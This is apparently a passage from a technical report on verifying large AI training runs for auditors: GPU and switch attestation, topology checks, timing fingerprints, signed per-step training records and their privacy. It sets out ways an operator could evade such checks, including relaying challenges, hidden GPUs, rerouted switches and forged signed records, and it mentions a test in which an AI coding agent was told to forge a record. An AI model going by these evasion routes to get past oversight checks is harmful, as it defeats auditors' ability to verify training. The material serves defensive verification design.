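The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* uses one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. This is adequate when one trusted tool generates both nonces, but a remote auditor would have to supply them or witness their generation. The version of the tool in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide* also accepts saved evidence files for the GPUs and switches, along with a single nonce. An auditor could presumably choose that nonce, let the operator collect the evidence, and run the check on its own computer.

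NVIDIA describes the topology check only as confirming that the devices are securely connected in the expected configuration. The verifier's claims suggest what it compares. A GPU's claims can list its interfaces to the NVSwitches. NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* has two matching entries: the switch's own interface identifier, and its interfaces to the GPUs. Let $s_1$ to $s_4$ be the identifiers that the four switches report for themselves, and let $N_i$ be the set of switch identifiers that GPU $i$ reports. In a correctly wired server,

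$N_i = \{s_1, s_2, s_3, s_4\}$ for every GPU $i$ from 1 to 8,

and each switch should list the same eight GPU interfaces. A GPU in a second server would report that server's switches, so relaying the challenge to it would fail the check.

This reconstruction is an inference, though code supports part of it. In a mirrored copy of release 2.6.3, NVIDIA's GPU verifier extracts the switch identifiers from the opaque block of the GPU's report, so the GPU signed them. Matching switches to GPUs may be less exact, because the published claims give each GPU a general identifier but no interface identifier. Someone who has only the claims can confirm that the four switches list the same eight interfaces, but not which GPU each one belongs to.

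Even a perfect match shows only that twelve devices share a server. An operator could relay the whole challenge to a second, untouched server, where all twelve devices would correctly list one another. To catch this, the auditor has to compare the identifiers with its roster and confirm that the training program has encrypted sessions with those same GPUs. NVIDIA's tool can't enforce the roster because users can't configure its built-in policy files, so the auditor would have to run that comparison separately.

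A cluster built from these servers would need 9,216 of them to match the example's GPU count. Each server would pass or fail attestation on its own, and even if all of them passed, the results would not show how the servers connect to each other.

### Unencrypted NVLink

The topology check has to compensate for the lack of encryption between the GPUs. NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier* explains that in ordinary confidential mode on these GPUs, NVLink lies outside the trusted area. A GPU's copy engine, the hardware that moves data in and out of its memory, must therefore encrypt everything before it goes onto the link, and the receiving GPU must decrypt it. This slows some workloads, so in Protected PCIe NVIDIA removed the encryption and treats NVLink as trusted.

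A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data on these links. According to the reply, however, the attacker needs a protocol analyser for a proprietary technology, will probably have to modify the circuit board to insert it, and may disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

Those obstacles might well deter a dishonest technician at a cloud company. They would do less to stop a state that wants to falsify its own training run, since it owns the boards and employs the user who might notice the tampering. The forum question is also about keeping data secret, while an auditor of training has to worry about data being changed. A device inserted into the link could alter gradients passing between two healthy GPUs, and without encryption or authentication the GPUs have no cryptographic way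 to detect it.

### What Vera Rubin adds

In a GB200 rack, NVLink joins 72 GPUs through 18 switch chips. If every GPU connects to every switch chip, a full comparison of neighbours would cover 1,296 connections per rack, compared with 32 in the eight-GPU server. A computer could still do this easily, but the switch tray doesn't supply its half of the data. None of the measurements NVIDIA lists for the tray identifies the GPU at the other end of a cable.

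NVIDIA's next rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA presents it as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus across the GPUs, the CPUs and the whole NVLink network. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims rack-scale performance close to that of unencrypted computing, and attributes this to NVLink and NVLink-C2C, the link that joins CPUs to GPUs.

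If the product works as described, it closes two gaps in the example cluster. It brings the rack's CPUs inside the protected boundary, which the published procedures can't do for the Grace CPUs of a GB200 rack. It also ensures that someone who taps a cable inside the rack finds only encrypted data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a precedent from the previous generation, in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. If a rack applied the same rule to every link, a GPU that failed attestation couldn't join the encrypted traffic, even if the operator had plugged it in.

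NVIDIA lists the seven new chips in its Vera Rubin platform as in full production, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that the platform began shipping in August. There is less evidence that customers can use its rack-scale security. In May, Red Hat (2026) wrote that NVIDIA's confidential computing ran on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and would run on Rubin in the future. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* names eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure. They may be adopting existing single-GPU or single-server products, so the article doesn't establish that any of them gives tenants a signed result for a whole Vera Rubin rack.

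NVIDIA's engineers treat rack-level attestation as unfinished. In the abstract for their June talk at an industry summit on confidential computing, Nertney and Gilson (2026) promise a multi-node solution from NVIDIA and discuss the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and NVSwitches as one trusted system. They then list problems the company has run into: implementations that differ across the industry, gaps in the standards for attestation policy, and the need to bind separate components into trusted subsystems to prevent relay and substitution. They say the industry has to solve these problems together.

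An auditor offered a rack-level result should ask what it contains. It might be a single signature from one controller that has checked everything else, in which case the auditor depends on that controller's firmware. It might instead be a bundle of more than a hundred separate reports, which the auditor needs neighbour lists or session keys to connect. The terms "encrypted" and "attested" describe each link and each chip, but whether they also describe the whole rack depends on how the reports fit together.

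### The network between racks

Traffic between racks leaves NVLink and crosses an Ethernet or InfiniBand network. NVIDIA's list of devices that attest over SPDM includes the network cards, the BlueField-3 DPU and the NVLink 6 switch chip, but no Ethernet or InfiniBand switch. It also omits the BlueField-4, the DPU in the Vera Rubin rack. An auditor would have to ask the vendor what evidence the unlisted devices can supply.

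A network card's evidence contains little information about the card's surroundings. The ConnectX-9's measurement list has several hardware configuration entries, but NVIDIA marks them as reserved and the card reports the placeholder value 0xFF for each, so an auditor can't learn anything about the wiring from them.

Cabling is hard to attest because a cable has no key and runs no firmware. A card can detect that something is connected to it, and network equipment commonly sends its name to its neighbour, but these messages are ordinarily unsigned. An operator could also draw up an accurate wiring plan for the auditor's visit and move the cables the next day.

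A switch's routing table determines which port each packet leaves by. Management software writes the table after the switch starts and rewrites it when links fail, so a hash of the firmware doesn't reflect the table's contents. Nor does the hash show whether port mirroring is on, a standard feature that sends a copy of one port's traffic to another port. A switch running approved firmware could, with one changed setting, copy all of a rack's unencrypted gradient traffic to a machine unknown to the auditor. A switch could in principle sign its current table along with its firmware, but the auditor would then need a new signature after every change and a way to judge whether the new table was legitimate.

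Optical circuit switches give an auditor even less to check. They redirect light from one fibre to another, typically with small mirrors, and never read the data. To the devices at either end, a change looks like a link going down and coming back up. An operator could use one to move a rack from the declared cluster to another within seconds or minutes, and the rack's GPUs would still produce valid evidence. For all three, the auditor mostly has to trust the operator or send someone to inspect the hardware.

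Encrypted sessions between GPUs in different racks would make the wiring matter much less. Data sent to the wrong place would be unreadable there, and a GPU would reject data that didn't come from its session partner. But some clusters use their switches to add up gradients in transit, which ordinary encryption prevents. The operator must either give up this feature or let the switches decrypt the traffic, in which case each of those switches needs a place on the roster, its own key, and evidence about its firmware and settings.

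### Devices that are not on the roster

The auditor can challenge only the machines it knows about, so even if they all pass, any number of other machines could be on the same network.

An unlisted GPU could undermine the operator's claim in several ways. It could receive a copy of the weights and continue training them in secret. It could compute gradients from text outside the declared dataset and send them to a listed GPU, which would add them to the next update. Or it could do part of the declared work, so that the run used more compute than reported.

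One proposed remedy is for compliant chips to check each other's certificates before they exchange data. In the example cluster, the operator and auditor could agree on a roster and build a Merkle tree from it, and each device would store the 32-byte root. When two devices connected, each would send its certificate, a signature over the other's nonce, and the 17 hashes that prove its place on the roster. If any check failed, the firmware would refuse the connection. Otherwise, the two devices would set up an encrypted session so that nobody could take over the link afterwards.

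The number of checks would be manageable. The GPUs in the example cluster form about 2.7 billion possible pairs, but most never communicate directly. Each rack contains 2,556 pairs, for a total of 2.6 million across all the racks, and each pair needs only one exchange when it connects. The refusal must happen in firmware that the operator can't replace or switch off, which is a harder requirement. If the training software made the check, an operator who controlled that software could remove the check.

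An operator could also evade the rule, because GPUs receive data from CPUs and storage as well as from other GPUs. For example, the operator could save a checkpoint to disk, train it further on hidden machines, and load the result back into the declared cluster as though it were an ordinary restart. No hidden GPU would connect to a listed one. Extending the rule to storage servers would help only if those servers could prove where their files came from. To check this, the auditor needs a record of the weights before and after each step, which information about the wiring can't replace.

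The rule also cannot detect a second cluster that never contacts the first. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes between checking that known data centres account for all their computing and checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. Mutual certificates help with the first problem, but states would have to rely on other means, such as whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, for the second.

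According to the same paper, security features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any method it considers, but they still face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Chips that turn out to be insecure might need replacing. Requiring every GPU to recognise its peers would bring all of these difficulties, and a fault in the roster could also stop the operator's training run.

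### Fingerprints from timing

Some evidence about a machine's layout doesn't require a vendor's key. Alpay and Alpay identify a GPU by how long its many small processors, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), take to reach its memory. The SMs are spread across the chip, so one far from a given region of memory waits slightly longer for data than one nearby. The pattern of delays is hard to change because it comes from the chip's internal network.

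Their program places one task on each SM and runs the SMs one at a time so that they don't slow each other down. Each SM reads a chain of memory addresses in which every read depends on the one before, and the program counts the clock cycles. This produces a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each memory region. A second program reduces the table to summary statistics and hashes them together with the source code, the settings and the archived raw data. This package is the topology certificate. Someone without a GPU can check the hashes and recalculate the conclusion from the summary statistics.

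Alpay and Alpay tested five rented GPUs from three generations, though not every GPU in every experiment.

| GPU | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Stability over six hours at full load, 358 snapshots | Median variation of 0.09 clock cycles |
| RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 | Assigning each SM's delay pattern to the right chip | 100% correct |
| V100 | Memory layout | One undivided region |
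| H200 | Memory layout | Two groups of 66 SMs, with a 31-cycle penalty for crossing |
| B200 | Memory layout | Two groups of 74 SMs, with a 30-cycle penalty for crossing |

The memory results look useful to a customer who wants to check that a provider has supplied the B200 they are paying for. The B200 has two dies in one package, and the delay between them is more than 300 times the variation measured on the RTX 5090. The result for identifying an individual chip is much weaker than "100%" suggests, because the two chips were different products with different numbers of SMs. A data centre contains thousands of GPUs of the same model, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that these can be told apart by timing.

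The certificate can also include an estimate of location. A signal in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of the speed of light, $c$. If a reply arrives after a round-trip time $\rho$, the machine can be no farther away than

$r = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \rho \cdot \frac{2}{3} c$.

For the B200, 169 measurement points around the world timed their connection to the machine. After discarding one impossible value, the analysis placed the machine within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and ruled out all eleven false locations. The nearest point measured 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres. For the V100, with fewer points nearby, the estimate was within 270 kilometres. An earlier test, which timed connections outwards from a rented machine in Sofia, was too imprecise to rule out Reykjavik.

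An operator can add delay but can't make a signal arrive faster than physics allows, so a short reply time is good evidence that the responding device is nearby, while a long one proves little. The nearby device might still be a proxy that forwards questions to a GPU elsewhere. Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint can detect such a proxy because it doesn't reproduce the enrolled GPU's delay pattern.

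That argument works best when the person who wants the answer runs the program, as a cloud tenant does. It is weaker for an auditor who receives a certificate from the operator. The hashes show that nobody changed the numbers after the operator committed to them, but the operator could have invented the numbers or copied them from an earlier run. A proxy could also store a recorded pattern and return it on request. Alpay and Alpay limit the claim to cooperative hosts and consider vendor attestation stronger where it is available.

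For a cluster, the larger limitation is that "topology" here means the layout inside one GPU. The experiments didn't measure NVLink, network cables or a GPU's position in a rack, and an error of 44 kilometres is too large to tell neighbouring buildings apart. An auditor might extend the idea by timing messages between GPUs, since GPUs in the same rack should answer faster than GPUs across a data hall. A relay to a building ten kilometres away would add at least 0.1 milliseconds to each round trip, which is easy to measure if the device always answers at the same speed. Signing a report probably takes longer than that and varies between requests, so the auditor would need a simpler, faster exchange built into the link hardware.

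## Recording what each training step did

The training software has to record what the GPUs compute, because signed hardware evidence doesn't cover it. The software can write an entry for every step as it finishes. This record is useful even without attestation, because it commits the operator to one detailed account of the run before anyone has chosen which parts to check.

### The fields of a step record

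An entry needs a commitment to all of the step's inputs and outputs, and enough information to repeat the calculation. The operator keeps the data and publishes only hashes.

| Field | What it fixes | False claim that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | The entry's place in the run | That no entries are missing from the middle |
| Hash of the previous entry | The whole history up to that point | That a history rewritten later is the original |
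| Code and configuration | The program, learning rate and other settings | That the step followed a different training rule |
| Batch | The tokens and their order | That the step used different text |
| Random seed | Every random choice in the step | That a failed replay was just bad luck |
| Weights before and after | The model on both sides of the step | That nobody changed the weights between steps |
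| Optimizer state before and after | The running averages on both sides | That nobody changed the averages between steps |

The "before" and "after" fields link the steps together. The weights after step 500 must have the same hash as the weights before step 501. If the operator trains the model further on hidden machines between those steps, the two hashes will differ unless the operator invents an entry for a step that supposedly turned one set of weights into the other. The invented entry would look like any other, so an auditor would have to replay the step to expose it.

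The optimizer state needs its own fields because it carries information forward. An operator who altered the running averages after step 500 could leave the weights untouched and still change the update at step 501. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a proposal for proving how a developer adapted an existing model, commits to both running averages of a common optimizer and also links the steps through a model digest:

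$h_{t+1} = H(h_t \,\|\, H(\Delta_t) \,\|\, \eta_t \,\|\, \text{meta}_t)$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the change to the model, $\eta_t$ is, going by the usual notation, the learning rate, and $\text{meta}_t$ includes the step number and a commitment to the batch. Hashing the change takes little compute in fine-tuning, where it may consist of a few small matrices. It takes more in a full training run, where the change is as large as the model.

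Some facts should be recorded in an opening entry, before the first step. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, the model's owner publishes hashes of the initial model and the dataset in advance. The owner also fixes the number of steps and a policy covering the optimizer, loss function, batch size, preprocessing and stopping rule. The checkers can then work out the batch schedule themselves, so a dishonest provider can't choose the order of the data. Someone who controls that order can steer a model to some extent while using only declared text.

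A frontier run rarely follows its plan so closely. Developers lower the learning rate, skip bad batches and return to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable. The record would need entries for these decisions, and the first entry after a rollback would have to identify the earlier step from which training continues. The abandoned steps should stay in the record, because they used compute and the operator may have learned something from them.

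These records take little space. An entry with eight SHA-384 hashes and a step number is about 400 bytes, so the example run's 259,200 steps need roughly 100 megabytes. The main overhead is computing the hashes.

### Hashing the weights

Standard hash functions read a file from beginning to end, and the result for each block depends on the result for the one before. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025), which describes a system for signing models and datasets, reports that a CPU takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. At that rate, a two-trillion-parameter model would take nine hours. The CPU also needs a copy of the weights before it can start, and someone could alter the GPU's copy after the CPU finishes hashing.

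The remedy is to split the weights into blocks, hash the blocks in parallel on the GPU, and then hash the hashes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does this for fine-tuning and uses the CPU only for the final combining step. Gan and Ghodsi assign each 8,192-byte block to its own GPU thread. Their fastest design reads the layers in place, while a simpler one first copies them into one continuous area and so needs twice the memory. On an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, the fastest design was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the larger speedups coming from hash functions that are slow on CPUs. For SHA-256, which modern CPUs have special instructions for, the speedup across all their designs ranged from 1.1 to 30 times.

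Vendors offer similar tools. NVIDIA ships a library called cuPQC, for which it claims a throughput of hundreds to thousands of gigabytes per second. *cuPQC-Hash*, the documentation for the library's hashing functions, lists SHA-384 and Merkle trees among the supported operations. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes a similar tool for Intel GPUs and claims that it takes less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but the paper's section on performance results is empty. The paper lists hardware attestation of the hashing as a future capability, so for now an auditor would have to trust the software that computes the hash.

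These speeds may be more than enough for a large cluster, because its GPUs can split the hashing among themselves. Suppose the example cluster trains a two-trillion-parameter model and keeps 14 bytes per parameter, two for the working weight and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. That is 28 terabytes, or about 0.38 gigabytes per GPU if the cluster hashes each byte once. At 100 gigabytes per second, which is below NVIDIA's claimed range, the hashing would take about four milliseconds of a 20-second step.

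Hashing only one copy of each byte leaves most of the GPUs' memory unchecked, because data parallelism puts copies of the same weights on many GPUs. A GPU whose copy differed from the others would compute different gradients. If every GPU hashed 100 gigabytes of its own memory, this would take one second, or 5% of the step. Hashing a random selection of the copies at every step would take less computation. Some of the hashing can also overlap with training, since the weights don't change until the optimizer updates them.

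An operator could instead hash only the checkpoints. With one checkpoint an hour, the example run would have 1,440 of them, each 180 steps after the last. To test an interval, an auditor would load one checkpoint, replay 180 steps and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This would occupy a cluster of the same size for an hour. Hashes at every step identify where the replay and the record diverge, and they prevent the operator from making up the steps between two checkpoints afterwards. They don't shorten the replay much, because it must still begin from saved weights.

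### One hash for the whole cluster

The record needs a single hash for the weights at each step, although thousands of machines hold them. A Merkle tree supplies it, as follows for the example cluster:

1. Each GPU hashes its shards in blocks and combines the block hashes into one.
2. Each compute tray combines the hashes from its four GPUs. The result, joined to the tray's number, becomes a leaf of the tree.
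3. Each switch tray gets a leaf too. It holds no weights, so its leaf can contain a fixed placeholder or, where the switches add up gradients, a hash of their settings.
4. One machine collects the leaves, adds empty ones to reach the next power of two, and computes the root, which goes into the step record.

The tree has 27,648 leaves, one for each compute or switch tray in the cluster. Since $2^{14} < 27{,}648 \le 2^{15}$, a proof that one tray's hash went into the root takes 15 hashes, or 720 bytes with SHA-384. An auditor checking a single 8,192-byte block of weights would need about 18 more hashes to get from the tray's leaf down to the block, bringing the complete proof to just under 1.6 kilobytes.

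Because the leaf includes the tray's number, the operator cannot swap two trays' contents without changing the root. *OVIG*'s general formula likewise hashes every element together with its position.

The leaves are easy to collect because they amount to 1.3 megabytes per step, and keeping all of them for 60 days would take about 344 gigabytes. Changes of layout are harder to handle. If a tray fails and the software redistributes the shards, the root changes even though the weights are the same, so the "after" hash of one step no longer matches the "before" hash of the next. The operator could either hash the same checkpoint in both layouts at every restart, or arrange the weight tree by position in the model's matrices and keep a separate list of which tray held which part.

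### How Training Witnesses builds its record

Liu and Sharma's Witnesses combines a record of every step with a check that the training matched that record. A recording program runs on the same machines as the training program and streams signed entries to a verifier. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer may be dishonest and controls the training script, the data pipeline, memory and storage.

The recorder first exports the update function as a compiled program with no hidden inputs, which the training frameworks PyTorch and JAX already support. It also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain an entire undeclared dataset. The first entry includes a nonce, hashes of the program and the initial state, and a public key. Another entry holds measurements of the recorder.

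At each step:

1. The recorder commits to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. The GPUs carry out the update, and the recorder commits to the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The recorder hashes the nonce, the previous entry and the new commitments, and derives a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1. If it falls below a set probability, 1% in the main tests, the recorder challenges the step.
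4. For a challenged step, the recorder runs the stored program again from the same starting state and compares the results. It also writes one randomly chosen weight from each version into the record.
5. If the trainer releases a checkpoint, the recorder hashes the whole checkpoint and writes a random sample of its weights into the record.

The challenge depends on commitments the trainer has already made, so the trainer can't wait to see which steps go unchallenged and cheat only on those. The trainer could still defeat the check by restarting until the challenges miss every false step, so the verifier allows one attempt per nonce and treats an aborted run as a failure. That rule would be hard to keep on a cluster of 73,728 GPUs, where crashes are routine.

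**The weights.** Instead of hashing all the weights at every step, the recorder multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashes the much smaller product. For a weight matrix $\theta$ with rows of length $d$, it computes

$r = \theta Q$, where $Q$ has $d$ rows and $l = \lceil p_{\text{sketch}} \cdot d \rceil$ columns.

The columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are perpendicular. If someone changes a row of $\theta$ by $\delta$, the product stays the same only if $\delta Q = 0$. Liu and Sharma prove that any nonzero $\delta$ satisfying this must alter at least $l + 1$ entries. With rows of 4,096 numbers and a sketch fraction of 1%, $l$ is 41, so altering 41 or fewer entries in a row always changes the product in exact arithmetic. The method suits GPUs, which are built to multiply matrices, and anyone who later gets a checkpoint can apply the same $Q$ to it.

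The recorder treats each number in the optimizer state as an integer, scrambles it with fresh random values and adds up the results. Two different states produce the same sum with probability at most one half. After $T$ independent rounds, the chance of missing a difference is at most $2^{-T}$, apart from the negligible chance of breaking the final hash.

**The batch.** One secure hash covers the entire batch. In addition, the recorder computes a rolling hash for every run of $L$ consecutive tokens:

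$F_r = t_r a^{L-1} + t_{r+1} a^{L-2} + \dots + t_{r+L-1} \bmod p$

where $t_r$ is the token at position $r$, $a$ is a constant and $p$ a large prime. An examiner with a copy of a test question can compute its rolling hashes and search the record for them. Finding them indicates that the model trained on the question. If they are absent and the record is sound, it didn't train on that exact wording, although a paraphrase would escape the search. These hashes would dominate the record at frontier scale. At eight bytes each, a batch of 100 million tokens would add 0.8 gigabytes per step, or about 207 terabytes over the example run.

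Each entry in the chain contains the hash of the previous entry, the public key for the next entry, and a signature. The recorder uses each private key once, then hashes it to derive the next one. Someone who steals the current key could therefore sign later entries, but can't recover the earlier keys needed to sign past ones.

### What the tests found

Liu and Sharma tested Witnesses on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. They substituted, added and removed training text at rates that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The system detected the changes almost every time while replaying 1% of the steps. An older statistical method, which relies on a model briefly memorising the text it was just trained on, was poor at detecting added text.

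They also tried to evade detection by adjusting the weights of a 100-million-parameter model to change its behaviour on chosen sequences, preserve its behaviour on others and leave the projection unchanged. They even confined the adjustments to directions that $Q$ should map to zero. The system still detected every altered model they report from this test. In a separate test with random changes, the changes that went undetected had a vanishingly small effect on the model's output.

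The largest model had 2.02 billion parameters, split between two H100 GPUs by tensor parallelism. With recording, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. Most of the delay came from writing the record and from copying the optimizer state to the CPU's memory in case of a challenge. An operator can copy the state less often, but must then replay more steps when challenged. Under Liu and Sharma's cost model, if a copy adds as much overhead as replaying a step, the best interval between copies at a 1% challenge rate is about 14 steps. The verifier needs one processor core and a fixed amount of memory to check the record, however long it becomes.

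A 1.19-fold slowdown would lengthen the example run from 60 days to more than 71. Liu and Sharma found that overhead grew fairly regularly with model size, but two billion parameters on two GPUs is too far from two trillion on tens of thousands for that trend to give a reliable estimate. Coordinating a replay over the whole cluster might add more overhead, or the copying might happen during the longer waits for the network and add no delay.

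Random challenges are also better at catching repeated cheating than a single false step. If a replay always exposes a false step, the chance that $k$ false steps all go undetected is $0.99^k$. This is 99% for one false step and falls below 1% at 459, or about two and a half hours of the example run. Liu and Sharma spread their simulated attacks evenly over training, but a careful cheater might concentrate the undeclared text in one step. They cite research reporting that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples, and a batch of 100 million tokens can hold a great many of them. An auditor worried about backdoors would want a much higher challenge rate, which would require correspondingly more replays.

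The mathematical guarantee is weaker still against small changes designed to leave the projection intact. In the worst case, a cheater alters $l + 1$ weights in one row and restores the optimizer state. A replay would then reveal the change only if the single weight it samples is one of those altered. With 42 altered weights out of two billion, and a 1% chance of a replay, the probability of detection is about two in ten billion. Support for the projection therefore comes from the experiments, in which changes large enough to matter didn't stay hidden.

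### The obfuscated signer

The recorder runs on the trainer's computer, so the trainer has the program that signs the record. To keep the signing keys secret, Liu and Sharma put the signing code in an obfuscated virtual machine, a program written so that people can't easily follow or alter it. They assume that the trainer can't imitate the program, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. For their proofs, they offer a zero-knowledge virtual machine as a sounder alternative. It produces a mathematical proof of what it executed, but it is slower, so they chose obfuscation for the practical version.

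The rest of the scheme depends on the trainer being unable to extract the signer's root key. The signer decides which steps to challenge, runs the replays and confirms that nobody altered the weights between steps. A trainer who extracted the key could write a complete record of a run that never took place, with valid signatures throughout. Because every user gets the same program, one successful extraction might compromise all their records. Streaming the entries to the verifier during training would prevent backdating, but a forger could still stream false entries at a plausible pace.

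There is little evidence that the obfuscation can withstand an attack. Liu and Sharma gave the packaged software to an AI coding agent running the language model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false record. The agent failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this wasn't a professional security audit, and they describe the protection of the recorder's Python code, which shares an interpreter with the trainer's code, as a best effort.

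This is probably adequate for a public leaderboard of research models, which is what Liu and Sharma built, since few researchers would spend months breaking a signer to improve their ranking. But a state under inspection could give a team of specialists years to break it on machines the state fully controls. To protect against that, the signing key would have to move into hardware, and the auditor would need evidence about the hardware.

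### What the record reveals

Developers regard much of a training run as a trade secret, and even a record of hashes alone can expose parts of it. The number of entries gives the number of steps, and the timestamps show when the cluster stopped. The amount of data hashed may indicate the model's size. Gan and Ghodsi's system can hash each layer separately so that an auditor can confirm that fine-tuning changed only some of them. A competitor who obtained those hashes could also see which layers changed.

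A hash also doesn't protect a value that people can guess. There may be only a few thousand plausible learning rates, and a competitor could hash them all and look for a match. The rolling hashes in Witnesses are designed to make this kind of matching easy. Its public leaderboard compares the hashes with a collection of known texts, and a publisher could use them to find out whether a developer had trained on its books.

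A salted commitment prevents guessing. The operator picks a random string $s$, the salt, and publishes

$C = \text{SHA-384}(s \,\|\, x)$

in place of the plain hash of $x$. Nobody without $s$ can test a guess, but the operator still can't substitute a different $x$ later. Each field and each leaf needs its own salt, because otherwise opening one commitment would allow people to test guesses about the rest. The operator can derive all the salts from one secret key and needn't store billions of them.

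Selective disclosure lets the operator reveal part of the record and keep the rest secret. If each entry is a small Merkle tree of its fields, the operator can reveal the batch size, along with its salt and a few hashes, without revealing the learning rate. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI / Cybersecurity* blog describes using Merkle proofs in the same way to show that a dataset contains an item without exposing the full dataset.

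Proving that a text is absent from the dataset is harder, because proving that other texts are present doesn't show that this one is missing. An examiner can search for the text's rolling hashes because they are unsalted. Salting them would protect the dataset but prevent public searches. The operator might then let an agreed examiner run the searches on its premises and publish only the answers.

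A shuffled dataset presents a related problem, since an auditor may want to know that the run used all of the declared data without learning the order. Gan and Ghodsi use a lattice hash, in which the hashes of separate items add up to the hash of the set:

$\text{LtHash}(S_1) + \text{LtHash}(S_2) = \text{LtHash}(S_1 \cup S_2)$

for sets with no items in common. The software adds each batch to a running total, and after one pass through the data the total should equal the hash that the data's supplier signed. The total is the same for every order, so it complements the batch hashes and can't replace them.

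Salts don't prevent disclosure when an auditor replays a step, because the auditor needs the actual weights, text and code. Liu and Sharma avoid this disclosure by having the recorder replay the step on the trainer's machines, which again raises the question of whether to trust the recorder.

### TRACE, a format for AI agents

Of the recent candidates for a standard that an auditor could use here, TRACE comes closest. It is a format for signed records of what an AI agent did. According to Linux Foundation (2026), the confidential-computing company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and contributed it to the foundation in August. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) first reported that the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work, but withdrew this after learning that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed the group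 from their statements.

The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* (2026) describes an agent that processes payments. It contains the model's name and a hash of its weights, a measurement of the confidential virtual machine, a hash of the policy in force, the number of tools the agent called, and a hash of the transcript. It has no field for a training step, a batch, or an optimizer state. One hash of the weights is enough for an agent, whose model normally stays the same while it works, but training changes the weights at every step.

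A training format could still reuse parts of TRACE: the IETF's standard envelope for attestation claims, the place for the verifier's verdict, and the anchoring of each record in an append-only public log. It could replace the section about the agent with the fields of a step record.

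## Tying the attestations to the training record

The operator now has signed evidence about GPUs, trays and switches, and a separate chain of entries for the training steps. Nothing connects the two yet, so an operator could gather valid evidence from the declared cluster and attach it to a record of training done somewhere else.

Tying an attestation to the training record requires a signature that covers both the device's identity and the hash of a step record. The GPU's attestation hardware, a program in a TEE, or logging firmware on the accelerator could produce that signature. These signers differ mainly in how much information about the step each can access.

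### The record's hash as a nonce

The simplest method needs only features that NVIDIA already ships. The operator builds the nonce from the auditor's challenge and the hash of the step record, as described for a single GPU, so the evidence was signed after both existed.

An idle GPU can sign the hash of work done elsewhere. The signature shows the auditor that a listed GPU was switched on and reachable at the time, but not that it did the work. If the operator later changes the record, it will no longer match the signed hash.

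Doing this on every GPU at every step would produce the 19 billion pieces of evidence calculated earlier for the example cluster. An operator could reduce that number by batching records. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running models on several parties' data, puts each party's function and output into a leaf of a Merkle tree and requests one hardware attestation for the root. An operator could do the same with 180 consecutive step records, which cover an hour of the example run. Each GPU would then sign once an hour, for a total of 106 million signatures across the cluster, but the earliest record in each batch would have no attestation for most of an hour.

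### A signing key inside a TEE

A program in a TEE can have access to more information about a step because it can run the training loop itself. The processor's quote can include the program's public key, as in Intel's sample token, so the auditor needs to check the quote only once. The program then signs every step record with the matching private key, and the auditor can trace each signature to a measured program on a known processor.

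*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes work on this approach at two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security. Hardware keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software first loaded and a session key, which signs any data or code loaded later for training. The paper notes that software of this kind can verify how someone used the hardware but can't prevent them from using it in other ways.

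An ordinary software signature takes about a millisecond or less, so most of the added time per step goes to hashing the weights. The weak point is the connection to the GPU, because the program sends matrices and gets results back without observing the arithmetic in between. Confidential mode on Blackwell GPUs helps by encrypting sessions, which lets the program confirm which GPU it is using and that nobody has altered the data in transit.

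*Towards TEE-Certified DP* covers older GPUs that lack this protection. In its design, the TEE holds the weights and optimizer state and applies the updates, while an untrusted GPU computes the gradients. The TEE then recomputes a random sample of the GPU's work to catch false results. The GPU therefore doesn't have to be trusted, but the recomputation runs on a CPU, which is far slower than a GPU. For a model with two trillion parameters, recomputing even a small sample might take longer than the training step.

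The private key is stored in the TEE's memory. Anyone who stole it could forge the record of a whole run, as could anyone who stole the key in Liu and Sharma's obfuscated signer.

### Signed records from each component

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) avoids that danger by keeping the signing key out of the program's memory. It was built for federated learning, in which several data owners train copies of a model on their own machines. The owners send their updates to a central provider, which averages them and returns a new model for the next round. Any owner could skip a privacy filter or change its dataset halfway through without the others knowing.

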